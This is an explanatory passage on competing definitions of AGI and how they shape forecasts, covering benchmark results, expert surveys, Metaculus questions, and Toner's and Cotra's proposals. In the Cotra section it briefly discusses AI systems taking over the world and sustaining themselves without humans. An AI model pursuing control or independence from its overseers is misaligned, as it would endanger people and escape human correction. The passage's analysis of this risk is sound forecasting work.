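High scores on tasks don't show that AI can replace people in their jobs, either. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the AI first and redoes the work if the result isn't good enough. If the task normally takes T hours, checking the AI's version takes c hours, and that version is good enough with probability p, the professional spends on average

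c + (1 − p) × T

hours. For a seven-hour task with an hour of checking and a success rate of one half, that is 4.5 hours, a saving of 36 percent. For an 11.5-hour project with a success rate of 21 percent, it is about 10.1 hours, a saving of 12 percent. The employer may need fewer professionals in both cases, but still needs somebody who can recognize bad work and do it again properly.

Fable 5's budget of $150 per project is far below the average price of $630, but it succeeded on only 15.8 percent of projects. A client who tried it on all of them could therefore pay up to about $950 for each acceptable one. Clients who knew in advance which projects suited it would pay much less.

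### Ball and Todd on the charter definition

Around the start of 2026, Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 met the charter definition of AGI. That model was much weaker than the current ones. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* scores it at 3.75 percent, or nine projects out of 240. Ball was wrong if the definition requires an AI to finish whole projects by itself. His claim is easier to defend if the charter means short computer tasks that a person has chosen and explained, though that stretches the meaning of "highly autonomous" a long way.

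Cotra replied in Planned Obsolescence with the example of running a profitable vending machine business, which Opus 4.5 couldn't do. She thought AI agents already surpassed experts on some one-shot tasks but struggled with long, open-ended projects because they learned poorly on the job and lacked flexible long-term memory. She doubted that better software around the model would be enough to fix this.

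Todd judged slightly newer models, mainly GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. He took the charter definition to mean that an employer would prefer to hire the AI for almost any job, and he thought AI clearly had not reached that point. His reading is stricter than the charter's wording in one way, because "most" work need not include almost every job. It may be more lenient in another, because the charter requires AI to outperform people, while an employer might well prefer an AI that is slightly worse than a person but costs a tenth as much.

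So Ball and Todd disagreed about what the definition meant at least as much as about the models. Todd's question is a good one because jobs include everything the benchmarks omit, such as finding out what needs doing and remembering what went wrong last month. Some of his evidence is out of date. He listed visual navigation and learning from experience among the things AI did worse than almost any person, but Astra has since beaten the human baseline on ARC Prize's games, which require some of both. Nobody has asked his question of a representative sample of employers who had tried the models of late 2026.

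### What the evidence implies on each reading

If "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter means self-contained computer tasks in well-paid occupations, AI probably already meets the "outperform" part of the definition. GPT-5.2 seems to have done so on GDPval a year ago. The definition also requires a system to be "highly autonomous," which is doubtful when a person has to supply each task and its full context.

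AI cannot do most whole remote projects. The best systems complete about a fifth of those on the Remote Labor Index, although that is more than eight times as many as a year earlier. It is unclear whether AI can do most work inside professional software. The pass rate on Agents' Last Exam is just under half, but the tasks were hand-picked, so AI might be able to do much more or much less than half of such work.

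No one has directly measured how many whole jobs AI can do. The project scores make it unlikely that AI could take over most jobs, since an AI that fails four out of five projects with a clear brief would struggle in a job where it had to write the brief itself. If the charter requires AI to actually be doing most work, the payroll data show that it was far from doing so in June 2026.

All the work benchmarks leave out manual labor. If manual work made up 40 percent of paid hours and AI could do none of it, AI would have to do five-sixths of the remaining work to reach half of all work, and it could never reach 80 percent.

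## How the definition changes forecasts, and the case for dropping the term

Current AI meets some readings of OpenAI's charter definition and falls well short of others, so readers can't interpret a forecast of AGI without knowing what the forecaster means by it. Even a careful definition doesn't always solve the problem. In one large survey, researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two milestones that look almost identical, and neither question used the term AGI.

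### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In fall 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, it told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service where being human is an advantage in itself.

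The combined forecast in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reached 50 percent in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. It reached 10 percent in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

These dates are in the wrong order. Machines that could do every task could do all the tasks in every occupation, so full automation of labor should be at least as likely as high-level machine intelligence in any given year. AI Impacts' definition even called an occupation "the task". The task question had 1,714 respondents and the occupation question had 774, so most people probably saw only one of them, and the dates could be out of order even if few people contradicted themselves. Something about the questions seems to have changed the forecasts.

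AI Impacts doesn't know what caused the gap between the task and occupation forecasts, but suggests several possibilities. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, which includes the respondents' own field. Thinking about a surgeon's whole job may make automation seem further away than thinking about "tasks" does. Some respondents may also have assumed that occupations include physical work and tasks don't, or may have ignored the instruction about adoption.

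Even before ChatGPT, researchers expected full automation of labor much later than high-level machine intelligence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 put full automation of labor 122 years away, about 77 years after their date for high-level machine intelligence. In the 2022 survey, the gap was 104 years.

Even with the same definition, the format of the question changed the forecasts. Some respondents had to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of existing, and on average they put it 17 years away. Others had to give the chance for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers put the 50 percent point 34 years away. AI Impacts weighted the two formats equally, so its date of 2047 lies between their separate results of roughly 2040 and 2057.

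In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used a much more detailed definition in a newer survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the human labor.

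According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050. Because the 2050 date is conditional, the forecast implies only a 40 percent chance of AGI by then, which is half of 80 percent. By the same arithmetic, the chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057, although this is approximate because it combines medians of separate answers.

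LEAP's AGI leaves out physical work and can cost more than people, so in those respects it is easier to reach than high-level machine intelligence. But the panel's date was later, even after more than two years of rapid progress. The panelists were a different group, and they may have been too cautious. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 a model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had measured 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before the survey closed it published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

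In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to expect AGI, as LEAP defines it, earlier than LEAP's panel did, but 18 months of results can't show how much earlier.

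### Recent forecasts and what they are about

Khosla's forecast that AI will be able to do 80 percent of all jobs from about 2030 depends on robots as well as office software, since the work he described to Fortune included farm labor and assembly lines. He expects the decade after 2030 to be chaotic and to go differently in each country, and mentioned that German labor law keeps robots from working in shops on Sundays.

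Legg's forecast is about cognitive ability rather than jobs. In an interview covered by The Decoder, he put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 percent, defining it as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which includes feats such as composing symphonies, three to six years after that. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent, provisionally estimating it at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

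Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed "Einstein Test" asks whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Hardly anyone alive in 1911 could have passed it, so his AGI is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to minimal AGI.

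The forecasting website Metaculus has a question about when somebody will announce "the first general AI system". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of the rules, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* has the rest. A single system must be able to:

- pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to unmask it
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, using robotic hardware
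- average at least 90 percent on a large set of exam questions in many subjects
- solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer

In mid-2026 the median forecast was November 2030, with a 50 percent chance that the date would fall between March 2028 and October 2036. In late October 2025 the median had been June 2033, according to the page for a related question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). The forecasters had moved their date more than two and a half years closer in well under a year. Because the question was the same, they had changed their minds about AI rather than about the meaning of AGI.

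Anthony's question is about a less demanding "weakly general" system, and its median forecast in mid-2026 was September 2027. Forecasters on the same website gave dates three years apart for two milestones, either of which a journalist might call AGI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives its milestones more specific names. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", meaning AI that is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. In November 2026 they put the chance that it arrives before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

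| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Khosla, March 2026 | AI can do 80% of all jobs | From about 2030 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical work | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | One system can pass four specified tests | Median November 2030 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
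| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | Over 50% chance before 2028 |

Khosla, Legg, Hassabis and the Metaculus forecasters could all be right. AI might master ordinary cognitive tasks in 2027 and the rarest ones in 2029, and in 2030 robots might become able to do most manual jobs and build the model Ferrari. Legg and the LEAP experts could also both be right, because a system that matches most people at everyday thinking could still be decades away from outperforming top radiologists, lawyers and engineers at their own work.

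Hassabis's forecast is harder to reconcile with the interval Legg gave in his interview. If full AGI arrives by the end of 2029, and at least three years after minimal AGI, then minimal AGI must arrive by the end of 2026. But in late November 2026 Legg still gave a 35 percent chance that it would not arrive before 2028. Legg may have shortened the interval since the interview, or Hassabis may mean something less demanding than Legg's full AGI.

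Lifland and colleagues disagree with the LEAP experts about more than definitions. An AI that beat the best experts at virtually everything would also beat 90th-percentile professionals at 90 percent of their tasks. It would fail to meet LEAP's definition of AGI only if it cost too much or wasn't on sale. Yet the LEAP medians imply only about a 20 percent chance by 2039, while Lifland and colleagues give at least 35 percent before 2028. Lifland and colleagues had six more months of evidence, and relied most on a METR report about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The rest of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve, and agreeing on a definition wouldn't resolve it.

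### Toner's case against the word

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that it was time to stop talking about AGI. If AI had improved smoothly, like a child going from preschool to a doctorate, it might have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time, and nobody would have had to ask which one a speaker meant. But AI has improved very unevenly, so it can meet one definition years before another. GPT-6 Astra, for example, beat the human baseline on ARC Prize's games but could do only about a fifth of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

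Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which can serve as a landmark from a distance but has no clear edge close up. When every AI system was narrow, "AGI" was a useful name for something much broader. She thinks the term stopped being useful in 2022 with ChatGPT, which was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways. By early 2026, serious people had announced the arrival of AGI at least three times, while others thought it was a decade or more away.

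She worries most about people who don't notice that they mean different things by "AGI". One person may use it for a 2025 chatbot with a few tools, another for AI that could run civilization without humans, and a third for a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain. An official who hears that AGI has arrived, and that nothing much happened, may ignore warnings about AI that could run civilization.

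Toner suggests that people name the change they expect and explain why it matters. For example, AI that fully automates AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and AI as adaptable as humans could cause permanent mass unemployment. She accepts "superintelligence" as a term for AI far beyond today's. It is also vague, but superintelligence is still far enough away that the word can indicate a direction. One of her readers replied that people were already misusing that word too.

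Her argument is persuasive about announcements, but the AI Impacts survey suggests that dropping the word would not be enough for forecasts. The survey's two questions included definitions and did not use the term "AGI", yet the answers were 69 years apart. The gap was even wider in 2016, when AI was far from meeting any definition of AGI, so small differences in wording affected forecasts long before AI's abilities became so uneven.

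### A self-sufficient AI population

Ajeya Cotra, who also tries to avoid the term, has proposed a milestone that is harder to misread than a percentage. In Planned Obsolescence, she describes a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems and physical infrastructure that could keep making copies of the AIs indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At the start of 2026, she thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

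To survive, the AIs would have to operate robots that repaired power stations and data centers. To multiply, they would eventually have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch those into chips, and build new power sources. When materials ran short, they would have to invent substitutes.

AI could become self-sufficient before or after it can do 80 percent of human work. AI that reached the 80 percent threshold would not be self-sufficient if the remaining 20 percent included repairing the power grid. A self-sufficient AI population might still fall short of the threshold, because it would not need to know how to cut hair or comfort a patient.

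Cotra chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain their own power supply would also destroy themselves. But she acknowledges that AIs might take control earlier, while they still depend on people for physical work, so the world is not safe just because no self-sufficient AI population exists.

Her milestone also depends on deployment. An AI that could run a power station doesn't make the AI population self-sufficient if people still run the station. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that laws or habits would delay them by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about the future, and using her milestone makes that disagreement clear.

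It would be hard to tell when the milestone had arrived, though, because nobody can remove all the humans to find out. Cotra expects a period when people still do a few tasks and no one is sure how replaceable they are.

### What the word is still good for

A term that is too vague for forecasting can still be a useful name for a goal. In *agi (disambiguation)*, on jasmi.news, the writer Jasmine Sun concludes that AGI is more an ambition than a technical milestone. She calls it a "Schelling point", something people can converge on without first agreeing on the details. She finds all-or-nothing talk of AGI misleading, but expects to keep saying "building AGI" as shorthand for a particular outlook.

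The term "AGI" also helps the public follow the debate. Many people have heard that companies are trying to build AGI, but few will learn what Top-Expert-Dominating AI is or how it differs from LEAP's AGI. Ng complains that "AGI" has become a term of hype, but he believes most people already expect AGI to do a job as well as a person they might hire, and he designed his Turing-AGI Test to fit that expectation.

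A shared word also makes it easier to hold companies to their promises. OpenAI's mission is still about AGI, so when Altman dismisses AGI as a marketing term, anyone can ask what that means for the mission. That would be harder if OpenAI had replaced AGI with a new milestone every year.

These are good reasons to keep the word for the goal, and Toner doesn't mind vagueness in a phrase like "AGI-pilled", which describes people who expect AI to be a huge deal soon. But these reasons don't justify using "AGI" in a forecast without defining it. Sun compares AGI with "tipping points" in the climate debate, which encourage people to keep asking whether the disaster has arrived while the damage builds up gradually.

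### What a forecasting question must specify

The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". He grades his predictions every year, and if a prediction has several conditions, he gives it full credit only when all of them come true. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this prediction has no definition of AGI, so there is nothing to grade it by.

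A forecasting question about AI doing human work needs a dated list of tasks and a dated human standard. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that had both. Machines had to do more than 90 percent of the tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations, better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. Without a dated list, people can disagree about whether to count jobs that don't exist yet. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, one forecast gave a 25 percent chance that AI would be intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. A reader negotiating a related bet insisted on counting any new positions that appeared by 2030 and on clearly defining "knowledge work".

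The question should also specify whether many programs can share the work. The 2019 survey let machines meet the standard "collectively", so Marcus's collection of job-specific programs could have passed. Metaculus rules out such a collection by requiring one system that is more than a set of specialized parts. The question should also set limits on cost and human help, specify whether it concerns capability or deployment, and state any assumptions, such as that governments won't halt AI development.

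To decide the result, Metaculus accepts a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Brockman's remark in September that "we're there" would not have counted. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that he didn't specify a definition or a test.

LEAP instead asked panelists how likely it was that more than half of the panel would one day agree that AGI exists. Answers to such questions are easy to misreport. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected one result after criticism. The average expert had predicted that 23 percent of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress most resembled a "rapid" scenario, which is different from giving that scenario a 23 percent chance.

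The exact wording and date in a forecasting question also matter. Longterm Wiki's copy of the Metaculus rules requires an average of 90 percent on the exam questions, while Manifold's copy also requires 75 percent in every subject. "By 2028" could mean by the start or the end of that year. Forecasters should say whether a predicted year is a median or an average, because a small chance of a very late date can make the average much later than the median.

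People could bet on Khosla's forecast if it were restated, for example, as a claim that on December 31, 2030, a single AI system on public sale will be able to do at least 80 percent of the paid work that Americans did in 2025, measured in hours. The system would have to match the median person paid to do each piece of work, at no more than that person's wage, with at most five minutes of human help per hour and no reprogramming between jobs. Three named examiners would draw 500 pieces of work at random, in proportion to the hours people spent on them, and the system would pass if it did at least 400 acceptably. A system that could do 85 percent of the work would almost certainly pass, one that could do 75 percent would almost certainly fail, and one that could do exactly 80 percent would have about an even chance of passing.
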